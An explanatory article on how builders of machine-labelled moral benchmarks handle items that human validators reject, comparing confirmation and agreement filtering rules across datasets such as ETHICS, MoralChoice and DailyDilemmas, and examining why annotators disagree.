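# Discarding human-rejected items from machine-labelled moral benchmarks

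## What happens when people reject a machine's moral label?

A moral benchmark is a set of test questions, or items, about right and wrong, with an answer key. Researchers use it to compare language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a prompt. Each item describes a situation and poses a question about it, such as whether the conduct is acceptable or which of two actions is better. Researchers report the share of a model's answers that match the key. A model that matches on 870 of 1,000 items scores 87%. The score measures agreement with the key, so it is evidence about the model's moral judgement only to the extent that the key can be trusted.

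*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes several sources of items for moral benchmarks. Some builders start from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and write scenarios to fit it. Others draw on psychological accounts of what people care about, collect verdicts from the public, or take real quarrels from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where users post dilemmas and judge one another's behaviour. A language model can produce thousands of scenarios in an afternoon, much faster than people can write them by hand.

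### Where the machine's answer comes from

Benchmark builders often decide the correct answer before the scenario is written. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a moral rule and asked for a short situation with two actions, the first following the rule and the second breaking it. Their prompt added that "it should be obvious to choose action 1". Other builders use a model to grade existing texts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a model placed short descriptions of acts on a five-level scale that starts at everyday behaviour with no clear moral weight. Both methods produce machine labels, which are answers that a language model supplied and the benchmark treats as correct.

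Neither procedure guarantees a sound label. Suppose a prompt asks for a violation of privacy and the model returns, "I read my teenage son's messages because I was worried about him." The sentence gets the label "wrong" because the prompt asked for a wrong act, but many readers will give some weight to the parent's worry and the son's age.

Builders therefore ask people to check the items. Evidence that this helps also comes from benchmarks that don't concern morality. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that raters who reviewed Icelandic language benchmarks found a clear difference in quality between those that people had helped to write, translate or verify and the rest. One faulty item pairs an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of a Sigurjón Nordal, whose first name does not appear in the article.

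A second model could check the labels more cheaply. Tang and Qu (2026) tried this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using grammar data in which each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. On the English set, models that chose between the two sentences agreed with human majorities more often than panels of five people did, but they caught far fewer of the labels that people reject than a single human judge did. Both results are possible because if people accept 95 of 100 labels, a checker that approves all 100 agrees with people 95 times and catches none of the five they reject. The same arithmetic applies to any benchmark in which people accept most of the labels, including moral ones.

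A validator is a person who checks an item or its label. For *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a set of everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4, people compared some of the dilemmas with Reddit posts to see whether they resembled real life, but did not check the moral answers. Checking a label means asking someone for a verdict, preferably someone who has not seen the machine's. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* left the benchmark's labels off the forms that its three annotators filled in.

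### One item, three validators

Three validators read the sentence about the worried parent without seeing the machine's label, "wrong". One answers "wrong" and two answer "not wrong", so the majority rejects the label.

A two-to-one vote against a label could come from a population in which nine in ten people would reject the label, or from one in which most would agree with it. The endorsement share, p, is the share of a stated population that would agree with an item's label, which here means the share that would call the parent's act wrong. Nobody observes p directly. If the builder draws three validators at random, a vote of one for the label and two against turns up in 43% of draws when p is 0.4, in 29% when p is 0.6 and in 24% when p is 0.1.

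Surveys on related questions give some idea of how opinion is divided. YouGov (2023) asked 12,259 US adults whether it is acceptable for parents to use technology to monitor their teenage children's text messages regularly, and no answer drew more than 35%. Half of American parents told Pew Research Center (2024) that they had looked through their teen's phone, though that doesn't necessarily mean they approve of doing so. In a survey for Google, Kantar found parents' belief in a right to supervise their teens online most pronounced in the United States and Brazil, while in Germany roughly half of parents claimed a right to monitor all of their teens' online activity. None of these surveys covered the item's case of one worried parent and one son, so none supplies p for it. They do show that a figure for p means little unless it is clear whose opinion it describes.

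### What the builder can do next

With the vote in hand, the builder has six courses open. Each leaves something different in the published file.

| Decision | Text in the published file | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine label | Unchanged | "Wrong" |
| Replace it with the human verdict | Unchanged | "Not wrong" |
| Repair the text | "I secretly read my son's messages after his school warned me that a stranger was writing to him" | Whatever validators say about the new text |
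| Send the item to an expert | Unchanged | The expert's verdict |
| Record the split | Unchanged | No single answer: one third "wrong", two thirds "not wrong" |
| Delete the item | None | None |

If the builder keeps the label, a tested model earns a point for agreeing with the model that wrote the item, even though two of the three people who read it disagreed. This can happen by default where people read only a sample. For *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o graded generated moral scenarios against 20 questions about their quality. The author then graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with the model's grades in over 92% of cases. A spot check like this estimates how often the model is wrong, but it doesn't correct errors in the items nobody read.

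Replacing the label keeps the item in the benchmark and reverses its effect on the score, since a model that answers "wrong" now loses the point. The new label has its own weakness, because it rests on two people's opinions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models with a human majority on ethical questions and uses that majority as a practical reference point, "not as moral ground truth".

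Repairing a rejected item makes sense when its wording caused the problem, but the repaired item needs a second round of checking because the validators voted on a different text. *MORABLES* (2025), a test in which models pick the moral of a fable from several options, used five annotators to review the material. They found 152 fables in which the moral or one of the wrong options needed replacing.

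When annotators disagree, an expert can make the final decision. For *D2VBench* (2026), a set of value dilemmas from daily life, two annotators judged whether each dilemma was clear and close to ordinary experience, and value experts settled the cases on which the annotators disagreed. If the finished file contains only the final labels, readers can't distinguish an expert's decision from a unanimous one. A builder can avoid this by keeping both records. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, reviewers assigned final labels to the unresolved cases and stored them separately from the individual annotators' answers.

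A further option is to publish the proportion of annotators who chose each label, called the label distribution, instead of one correct answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of model answers that was first released with only the mean of five annotators' scores and later with the individual scores as well. Items without a single correct answer need to be scored differently. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two methods. The model can either predict the distribution of human answers or earn the point for any answer that trustworthy annotators support.

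The same work describes deletion as the simplest approach, in which the builder treats ambiguous examples like mislabelled ones and discards both. The parent's sentence, its label and its three votes disappear. A reader who sees only the retained set, the items left after filtering, cannot tell what the builder removed. Papers don't always explain the procedure either. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Only 34.1% of the tasks came with released guidelines, and papers often left out how annotators' disagreements were resolved. The researchers add that a step's absence from a paper does not prove it was skipped.

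### Two rules for deleting

A benchmark builder who deletes items needs a rule for which ones to keep, and two kinds of rule are easy to confuse. A confirmation rule keeps an item only if enough validators agree with the machine label. An agreement rule keeps an item only if enough validators agree with each other, whether or not they agree with the label. If the only possible answers are "wrong" and "not wrong", and k of n validators agree with the label, the confirmation rule keeps the item when k ≥ t, where t is the number of validators required. The agreement rule keeps it when k ≥ t or n − k ≥ t.

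When three validators judge the parent's item with a threshold of two, only one agrees with the label, so the item fails the confirmation rule. The other two agree with each other, so it passes the agreement rule. With these settings the agreement rule deletes nothing, because when three people choose between two answers, at least two always agree.

Five validators and a threshold of four make a better test. Suppose the machine labels an item "wrong". If one validator says "wrong" and four say "not wrong", the confirmation rule deletes the item and the agreement rule keeps it. A builder who keeps it must then publish either the human verdict or, knowingly, a label that four of the five validators rejected. If two say "wrong" and three say "not wrong", neither side reaches four, so both rules delete the item. An item cannot pass the confirmation rule and fail the agreement rule at the same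 threshold, because validators who agree with the label also agree with each other. The only extra items the confirmation rule removes are therefore those on which people largely agree in rejecting the machine's label.

Benchmark builders apply the same tests to labels that people wrote. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) required, among other conditions, that four of five annotators choose the answer the researchers intended. *HateCheck* (2020), a test for hate-speech detectors, also required confirmation from four of five annotators.

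### Mislabelled, unclear and contested items

Both rules count votes, regardless of the reasons behind them. Those reasons can differ a good deal, as a few more invented items show. The machine label for each item is "wrong".

If a machine labels "I woke my neighbour at three in the morning because her kitchen was on fire" as morally wrong, nearly everyone would disagree with it, so p is close to zero. The item is mislabelled, and validators who reject the label have caught the machine's mistake.

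An item is unclear when its text omits or blurs a fact that the verdict depends on. An example is "I took two hundred euros out of my sister's drawer." Most people would call this theft if the money was hers and she didn't know it was being taken, but there is little to judge if she was keeping it safe for the speaker. Validators who vote differently on an unclear item may have pictured different situations, and adding a clause might lead them to agree.

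A contested item is one that people understand in the same way but judge differently, such as "I eat meat, although I could stay healthy without it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists meat-eating among the standard examples of moral dispute, alongside capital punishment, euthanasia and abortion. It also notes that many moral disputes stem from disagreement about non-moral facts; for example, two people may differ over the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" only if it would persist even in ideal circumstances, and how much existing disagreement is radical remains an open question. A contested item does not have to meet that standard, since its validators need only have understood the text in the same way.

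Validators also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues distinguish legitimate differences of judgement from annotation errors, such as misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong button. Two such errors among three validators are enough to get a good item discarded.

The item about the worried parent could be unclear or contested. It seems unclear because the sentence leaves out the son's age, the cause of the worry and whether he knew that his parent might look. But two people could have all of those facts and still disagree about how much privacy a parent owes a fifteen-year-old, which would make the item contested. A two-to-one vote isn't enough to tell which it is, and a builder who deletes the item never has to find out. Besides the mistaken label, the benchmark then loses a situation that needed one more clause, if a fact was missing, or, if people really disagreed, a case where a model's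 answer would have placed the model on one side of a human dispute.

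## Which filtering rules do moral datasets use, and how much do they remove?

Researchers were discarding disputed moral items before language models wrote any of them. An early example is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples from *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which tests whether models can predict moral judgements that most people share. Later builders often had a model write the items but still had people check them. They reported discarding between 6% and 66% of the items, only partly because of disagreement about morality.

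### A filter for human-written scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the short scenarios in ETHICS. The scenarios cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The label came before the text, as it does with a prompted model. For the everyday scenarios, a writer had to describe one act that was clearly wrong and another that was "not clearly wrong".

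Some of the filtering in ETHICS happened in the instructions to writers. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment because they did not want models to classify ambiguous dilemmas. A count of deleted items does not include these exclusions, since the items were never written. The researchers also assume that a scenario contains every fact that matters, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it.

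Other workers then relabelled what the writers had produced. The size of the panel and the threshold depended on the theme.

| Theme | Workers per item | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties, everyday morality | 5 | Examples on which at least four agreed |
| Virtues | 3 | Character traits on which all three agreed |
| Well-being | 7 | Sets of scenarios for which a majority accepted every step of the ranking from more to less pleasant |

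For the first row, Hendrycks and colleagues write only that four of the five workers had to agree. This could mean agreeing with the writer's label (a confirmation rule) or with each other (an agreement rule). Under an agreement rule, an example could stay in the dataset with the opposite of its writer's label.

An agreement rule of this kind lets many contested items through. If 60% of people would call an act wrong and 40% would not, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will agree 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they will agree on the view that most people reject. Requiring three workers to be unanimous is stricter, but the item would still pass 28% of the time.

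The longer scenarios in ETHICS come from r/AITA and were filtered much more strictly. The researchers kept a post only if the comments that gave a clear verdict had at least 100 upvotes in total and at least 95% of those upvotes went to the same verdict. An act on which 80% of people agree would pass the four-of-five test about three times in four, but 100 independent voters would almost never reach 95% agreement on it. Votes on a Reddit post aren't independent, though, because many are upvotes for a verdict someone else had already written. The researchers also removed highly sexual or political posts and then discarded more to balance the two labels, so a missing post may have been uncontroversial.

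About 1,000 disputed posts, with votes split between 40% and 60%, form a separate set without labels, which tests whether a model can recognise disagreement. A post on which 80% of voters agreed is in neither set, because it is too disputed for the main data but not evenly split enough for the unlabelled set.

ETHICS also has a filter that selects difficult examples instead of removing them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate examples, measured their errors on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times with different divisions. The examples with the largest errors became a "Hard Test" set. The ordinary test set is a sample of the remaining examples, after an additional round of consensus cleaning. The two sets therefore differ both in difficulty for small models and in how much human checking they received, so a gap between a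 model's scores on them has at least two possible causes.

The published sizes of the ETHICS tasks count only the items left after cleaning. The commonsense morality task, for instance, has 21,759 scenarios across its three subsets. Calculating how much a filtering rule removed also requires the count from before the filter.

### Why 455 of GPT-4's scenarios disappeared

Scherrer and colleagues give the starting and final counts for MoralChoice, their survey of moral scenarios. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 low-ambiguity scenarios, 25 at a time, each built around one of ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not deceive" and "Do your duty". The finished set has 687. The drop of 455 scenarios, or 40%, does not measure how often people reject GPT-4's moral labels, because several other things happened between the two counts.

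The researchers first read the scenarios themselves and discarded those that were incoherent, had no bearing on moral decisions, or required knowledge of a profession's jargon. They also discarded scenarios they found ambiguous, so some of the removal for ambiguity took place before any annotator had voted. To find scenarios with similar wording, a program then counted the words in each text, measured the similarity of the counts on a scale from 0 to 1, and dropped one of any two scenarios that scored above 0.6. It did this once for the situations within each rule and once for the full texts across all rules.

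Annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then judged the remaining scenarios. About nine in ten of these annotators lived in the United States. For each scenario, three annotators answered the question "Is action 1 clearly preferred over action 2?", where action 1 was the one GPT-4 had written as the right choice. This is a confirmation rule with a threshold of two out of three, and the wording of the question reveals the expected answer.

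The wording also makes the reason for a rejection unclear, because annotators answer "no" whether they prefer action 2 or find the two actions equally good. Scherrer and colleagues describe the scenarios that failed the vote as ambiguous, but a scenario would also have failed if GPT-4 had got the answer the wrong way round.

All three annotators gave the same answer to the "clearly preferred" question for 90.01% of the low-ambiguity scenarios, which may roughly limit how much of the loss came from split votes. It isn't certain which scenarios this figure covers, because no whole number of scenarios out of 687 gives 90.01%. If it covers every scenario the annotators saw, they split on about a tenth of them. That would be at most 114 scenarios, even if the earlier steps had removed nothing, and some of the splits must have been two-to-one votes to keep the scenario. At least 341 of the 455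 removed scenarios would then have been removed for other reasons, such as duplication, incoherence or all three annotators answering "no". If the figure covers a smaller group, it sets no such limit.

The other half of MoralChoice is a useful comparison, because annotators did not vote on which of its scenarios to keep. For these high-ambiguity scenarios the authors wrote 100 examples by hand and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 2,000 more in the same style. They then removed duplicates, incoherent texts and scenarios with too obvious an answer, which left 680. Two thirds of the material disappeared without a single annotator rejecting a label. The older model probably wrote worse scenarios than GPT-4 did, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but a large loss is clearly possible without any dispute among validators. (Anyone checking the counts should also know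 that the paper gives the size of the whole survey as 1,767, while its two halves add up to 1,367.)

A vote like this doesn't guarantee a good item either. In one of GPT-4's scenarios, a surgeon performing a high-risk operation can either follow the surgical guidelines or "make a critical mistake during the operation." Nobody decides to make a mistake, so the item doesn't test a moral choice. Three annotators would still have good reason to agree that the first action is preferable.

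### Items that people agree on and builders still remove

Some filters rely on human judgments about something other than which action is right. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether added context pushes a model towards breaking a moral rule, for example when the hostages in a story become the decision-maker's own family. They started with the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice. Their design needs one action that breaks the rule and one that doesn't, so they kept only the scenarios where the original annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule the scenario was written for.

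This left 544 scenarios, or 80%. Of the 136 that Sauter and Schirmer dropped, only 42 had an action on which the annotators reached no majority. (They could answer "Unsure", which would explain how three people can end up without one.) In the other 94, the annotators agreed either that neither action broke the rule (65 scenarios) or that both did (29). Most of the dropped scenarios were therefore ones that the annotators agreed on but that lacked the structure the study needed.

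Nine of the scenarios that stayed show how an agreement rule differs from a confirmation rule. The prompt for the machine-written scenarios asked for a first action that follows the moral rule and a second that breaks it. Annotators agreed that 535 scenarios fit this pattern and that these nine reversed it. A confirmation rule would have deleted the nine, but Sauter and Schirmer kept them because they required only one violation, in either position, and went by the annotators' answer.

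Their rule also leaves moral disagreement in the data. People can agree that helping a terminally ill mother to die breaks the rule "Do not kill" and still disagree about whether her child should help. A high rate of agreement on such labels therefore shows only that people read the rule in the same way.

A later step removed more scenarios than the agreement rule did. Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o to add up to three kinds of context to each scenario: a benefit of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship to the person affected. They left out additions that didn't fit, such as a relationship in a story with only one person, and reviewed the rest by hand. Of the 544 scenarios, 302 had at least one usable addition and were kept.

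The loss was very uneven. At least 49 of the 55 scenarios about killing remained, because 49 received a version with a close relationship. At most 18 of the 67 scenarios about breaking promises remained, because all three kinds of addition together produced only 18 versions. The dataset began with more scenarios about promises than about killing but ended with far more about killing, for reasons unrelated to people's moral verdicts.

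Liga and colleagues also asked their annotators about more than the verdict. The researchers wrote the items themselves, so their study shows how items carefully written by people fare under a strict human check. Each item is a pair of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground. The researchers needed some pairs that differ morally, some that differ by another standard, such as good manners or prudence, and some in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which group each pair belonged to.

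Before collecting any ratings, the researchers set three tests that a pair had to pass to stay in the set. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended phrase, and at least four had to identify the intended type of standard. The annotators also rated how far the difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The median rating had to be 2 or more for a moral pair and 1 or less for any other pair.

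Only 15 pairs failed, nine of them from the 89 moral pairs. Liga and colleagues report that in these 15 a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, annotators agreed almost completely about which phrase was better (0.977), but less about the type of standard, including whether it was moral (0.738).

Liga and colleagues also filtered pairs by the models' own answers, keeping a pair for a given model only if that model preferred the better phrase by a minimum margin. This left between 57 and 80 of the 80 moral pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. The filter suits a study of how models produce a moral preference, which needs cases where the preference exists. In a benchmark, it would remove the errors that the score is meant to count.

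| Dataset and step | Who wrote the items | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, low ambiguity, all steps | GPT-4 | 1,142 | 687 | 40% |
| MoralChoice, high ambiguity, authors' review | text-davinci-003, from the authors' examples | 2,000 | 680 | 66% |
| Contextual MoralChoice, agreement on one violation | As in the row above | 680 | 544 | 20% |
| Contextual MoralChoice, usable context | As above, with additions by GPT-4o | 544 | 302 | 44% |
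| Moral-circuits pairs, annotators' ratings | The researchers | 242 | 227 | 6% |

The items had been selected to different degrees before they were first counted, so the percentages can't be used to rank the rules by strictness. Liga and colleagues counted pairs that had already passed their own checks on length and wording. The 1,142 scenarios from GPT-4 were raw output, including duplicates.

Some of the removed material is public. The 136 scenarios that Sauter and Schirmer dropped are still in MoralChoice, a public dataset that labels the rules each action breaks. Liga and colleagues released their pairs and ratings, and discuss the rejected pairs in an appendix. They ran every model on all the candidate pairs before they knew which ones annotators would reject, so the results could not affect which pairs were removed. The low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice contains only the 687 scenarios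 that passed filtering.

### What unanimity would cost on everyday dilemmas

A dataset builder who wants only undisputed items may keep only those on which all annotators agree. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, collected ratings that can be used to estimate how many items this rule would remove. For a study of demographic bias, they adapted 100 of the dilemmas that GPT-4 had written for *DailyDilemmas*. GPT-4 rewrote the dilemmas in the third person and without demographic clues, and people reviewed the rewrites. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students and must either report it or stay silent. Three annotators independently chose one of the two options for each dilemma, first from the text alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each option.

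From the text alone, the three possible pairs of annotators agreed on 65, 65 and 68 of the 100 dilemmas, an average of 66%. The share on which all three agreed follows from this. With two options, three annotators either agree unanimously, which makes three agreeing pairs, or split two to one, which makes one agreeing pair out of three. If u is the unanimous share and a is the average pairwise agreement, then

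a = u + (1 − u)/3, and so u = (3a − 1)/2.

When a is 0.66, the share of unanimous dilemmas, u, is 0.49. A rule requiring unanimous agreement would therefore remove 51 of the 100 dilemmas, and a confirmation rule would remove at least that many.

The bad consequences made little difference. After reading them, the annotators agreed unanimously on 52 dilemmas, up from 49. But they had already answered each dilemma and may have been reluctant to change their answers.

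Requiring only four of five annotators to agree would delete fewer dilemmas, between 29% and 43% depending on how the disagreement is spread over them. If every dilemma divides the population in the same proportion, a pairwise agreement of 66% corresponds to a division of about 78 to 22, and at least four of five random annotators would agree on 71% of the dilemmas. If instead 68% of the dilemmas divide the population exactly in half and everyone agrees on the rest, the pairwise agreement is still 66%, but the rule would keep only 57.5% of the dilemmas. Any other spread with the same pairwise agreement gives a result between these two.

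These estimates rest on three annotators and 100 dilemmas. Sampling error alone gives the 49% figure a margin of about ten percentage points either way. The estimates also come from texts that GPT-4 wrote as dilemmas. When Scherrer and colleagues asked for scenarios with an obvious answer, three annotators gave the same reply about 90% of the time, so the instruction to the model may affect how many items are removed as much as the threshold does.

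How much a filter removes also depends heavily on the question annotators are asked. Shafiei and colleagues also asked which option was better for the person described in the dilemma, whatever its moral quality. Pairs of annotators agreed on 98, 96 and 94 of the same 100 dilemmas, which means all three agreed on 94, and a unanimity rule would have removed only six. The same three people agreed only about half the time on whether to choose an option.

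Shafiei and colleagues did not delete anything for lack of agreement and settled every column by majority vote. For 51 of the 100 dilemmas, the decision people made from the text alone rests on a vote of two to one, as in the case of the parent who read a son's messages.

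## Are rejected items mistakes or real moral disagreements?

Requiring unanimous agreement would have removed 51 of the 100 everyday dilemmas that Shafiei and colleagues studied. Whether the remaining 49 would make a better test depends on why the annotators split over the others. Some dilemmas may have been badly written, while others may have divided annotators who understood them but disagreed about, for example, how much loyalty a teacher owes a friend.

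### The case for deletion

Wrong labels in the answer key can give the worse of two models the higher score. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong. A model that agrees with people on every item scores 97%, while a model that makes the same 30 mistakes as the labeller scores 100%. The risk is greater when a language model wrote the key, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

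Small error rates also matter more as models improve. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl expect much of a benchmark's future value to come from comparing systems that are already highly accurate. They write that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. More items won't help if 2% of the labels are wrong, because a faultless model would score only 98%.

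When the text of a moral question is unclear, the answer depends on a guess about the facts. Two models with identical moral views could answer the item about the two hundred euros in the sister's drawer differently because only one interprets it as theft, and only one answer would be scored as correct.

Bowman and Dahl also describe a subtler problem with items on which people reasonably disagree. People who take the test report their own judgement, while a model can learn from training examples which answer is most common. If every item divides people 60 to 40 and the key follows the majority, people score 60% on average, while a model that always predicts the majority answer scores 100%. The model then looks superhuman, although it has only learned what most people say.

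Bowman and Dahl want labels to be reliably correct. They think repeated annotation can fix most careless errors, and careful pilot work can fix most unclear instructions. Where disagreement is legitimate, they would either discard ambiguous items like mislabelled ones or keep them without a single correct answer, depending on the benchmark's goals. A builder who discards an ambiguous item can sometimes still cover its topic with a multiple-choice question in which one answer is debatable and the others are clearly wrong. For example, a question about a colleague who bullies students could offer "talk to him privately first", "join in" and "blame the students". Any sound model should choose the private talk, even if people disagree about whether it is enough.

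Keeping ambiguous items requires many more judgements per item. Bowman and Dahl estimate that labelling a simple pair of sentences takes at least 45 seconds. At $15 an hour, ten judgements would cost about $1.88 and three about 56 cents.

There is a strong case for deleting rejected items from a benchmark that tests whether a model knows norms nearly everyone accepts, since contested items don't belong there. If the benchmark is meant to describe a model's values, that case applies only to mislabelled and unclear items, and the builder needs some way to distinguish them from items that people really disagree about.

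### Three disputed tweets

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tested deletion on moral data that people had labelled. The largest gains came from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US presidential election. Trained annotators marked the moral concerns each tweet expressed, choosing from five virtues and their opposites (care and harm, for example), or marked the tweet as non-moral. They were identifying the values in a text rather than judging whether someone acted wrongly.

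The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If P_j is the share of a tweet's labels that are of type j, the entropy is

H = −Σ P_j log P_j.

Entropy is zero when every annotator gives the same single label, and it rises as the labels spread over more types. Three of the high-entropy tweets concern protests over Freddie Gray, who died in 2015 after Baltimore police arrested him, or use the slogans of such protests.

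One tweet reports that Gray was unarmed, needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, and died that day. The labels harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral each received two votes from annotators, and authority and subversion received one each. The researchers think the tweet expresses several moral concerns, so many of these labels could be right at once. Another tweet reads "no justice, no peace", and its labels included degradation and non-moral, which the researchers consider unrelated to the text. In a third, the writer welcomes the arrest of six officers and asks who the thugs are now. The researchers say its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police.

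Filtering by entropy would remove tweets with several valid labels, tweets with poor labels and tweets that divide people politically. It can even count against a tweet on which all annotators agree. If every annotator marks a tweet as both harm and cheating, each label has a share of one half, so the entropy is log 2.

To see whether deletion helped, Mokhberian and colleagues removed the highest-entropy texts, trained a classifier to predict the majority's choice, and compared the result with removing the same number of texts at random. Removing high-entropy texts improved classification on the Twitter corpus, helped only slightly on Reddit comments, and did not help on news articles. In the news corpus, each annotator looked for only one assigned moral concern. Two annotators who highlighted the same sentence for different concerns therefore appeared to disagree, and a sentence that only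 one person highlighted had zero entropy even if that person was wrong.

The improvement on Twitter has at least two explanations. The classifier may have learned more from cleaner examples, but the test was also easier because the researchers filtered the corpus before splitting it into training and test data. They also broke ties in the majority vote at random. Four labels tied on the tweet about Gray's death, so even a perfect reader would have only a one-in-four chance of matching the chosen label. Removing such tweets would raise accuracy even if the classifier had learned nothing new.

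The researchers also tried a more selective method, dropping an individual label when the tweet's wording resembled texts with other labels more than texts with the same label. The tweet could stay in the data with its remaining labels. This method improved classification on all three corpora, although the test data were again filtered. The researchers warn that deletion could remove the judgements of particular groups, and suggest balancing what is discarded across groups.

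### How much disagreement comes from the wording

People often vote differently because they read a sentence differently. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* with AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. The question for each pair is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous and come with a rewrite for each reading.

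Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair of sentences in the experiment. For the pair "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", four workers saw a contradiction and five chose "neither". When the first sentence was "John and Anna are married to each other", all nine saw a contradiction. When it said that they are both married, seven chose "neither".

Agreement on the ambiguous pairs rose from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Workers accepted the true readings as possible 96.7% of the time, including readings they had not necessarily used themselves. But they were fairly lenient, and also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were loose paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.

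This is a good reason for benchmark builders to try rewriting an item before deleting it. It doesn't show how much moral disagreement comes from wording, because Liu and colleagues chose these pairs for their ambiguity and none of them requires a moral verdict.

Offensive language is closer to moral judgement, and ambiguity seems to explain less of the disagreement there. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, examined 2,574 tweets, each labelled by five crowdworkers who did not all agree on whether it was offensive. A linguist recorded the most likely cause of each disagreement.

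| Main cause of disagreement | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or tolerance of swearing | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless annotation | 12 | 0.5% |

The number of careless errors is low partly because strict quality control had already excluded unreliable workers. It is also not evidence of how often machine labels are wrong, because people had labelled these tweets. The other figures are rough because about 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and a second linguist who coded 200 of them reached only moderate agreement with the first (a kappa of 0.59). The linguists also did not have the workers' reasons, so they sometimes inferred personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic.

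Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) reached a compatible result in *ToxiREX*, using Reddit comments in six languages. They reviewed cases where native speakers seemed to disagree about what a potentially toxic comment implied, and found that the different readings were often defensible.

### Applying a guideline or giving an opinion

The meaning of a split vote also depends on what the builder asked people to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, and the labels work like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, people apply the belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

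Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by asking three groups of 20 annotators which of 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

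People agreed more when they had detailed guidelines. With only a short definition, they agreed no more than when they were asked for their personal feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. If the builder of a moral benchmark asks people only "Is this wrong?", the answers are likely to be opinions too, even if the builder thinks of them as correct or incorrect.

Suppose the guidelines tell validators to count every lie as wrong, whatever its motive. A validator who approves of a white lie has then either misapplied the rule or found a case the guidelines failed to settle, so the vote or the guidelines need correcting. If the builder instead asked for validators' own views, the same vote may be the information the builder wanted. It could still be a mistake, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this descriptive approach makes mistakes harder to distinguish from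 differences in belief.

Strong agreement under detailed guidelines shows that annotators can apply the rule consistently, but they may not endorse it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) that annotators can also agree because they all misunderstand a concept or follow a vague instruction in the same way.

### Finding out why validators rejected an item

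Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and found that problems that look alike in the votes often need different remedies. To choose a remedy, a builder can ask each validator to give a one-sentence reason with the verdict. The builder can then ask whether a missing fact would change the verdict, have validators review one another's reasons, and recruit more validators if the result is still uncertain.

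Asking about missing facts is useful because readers can fill in a gap without noticing and think the text is complete. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a message containing it is hate speech depends on who wrote it.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of reviewing reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs of the same type as those in AmbiEnt and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, without the writers' names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

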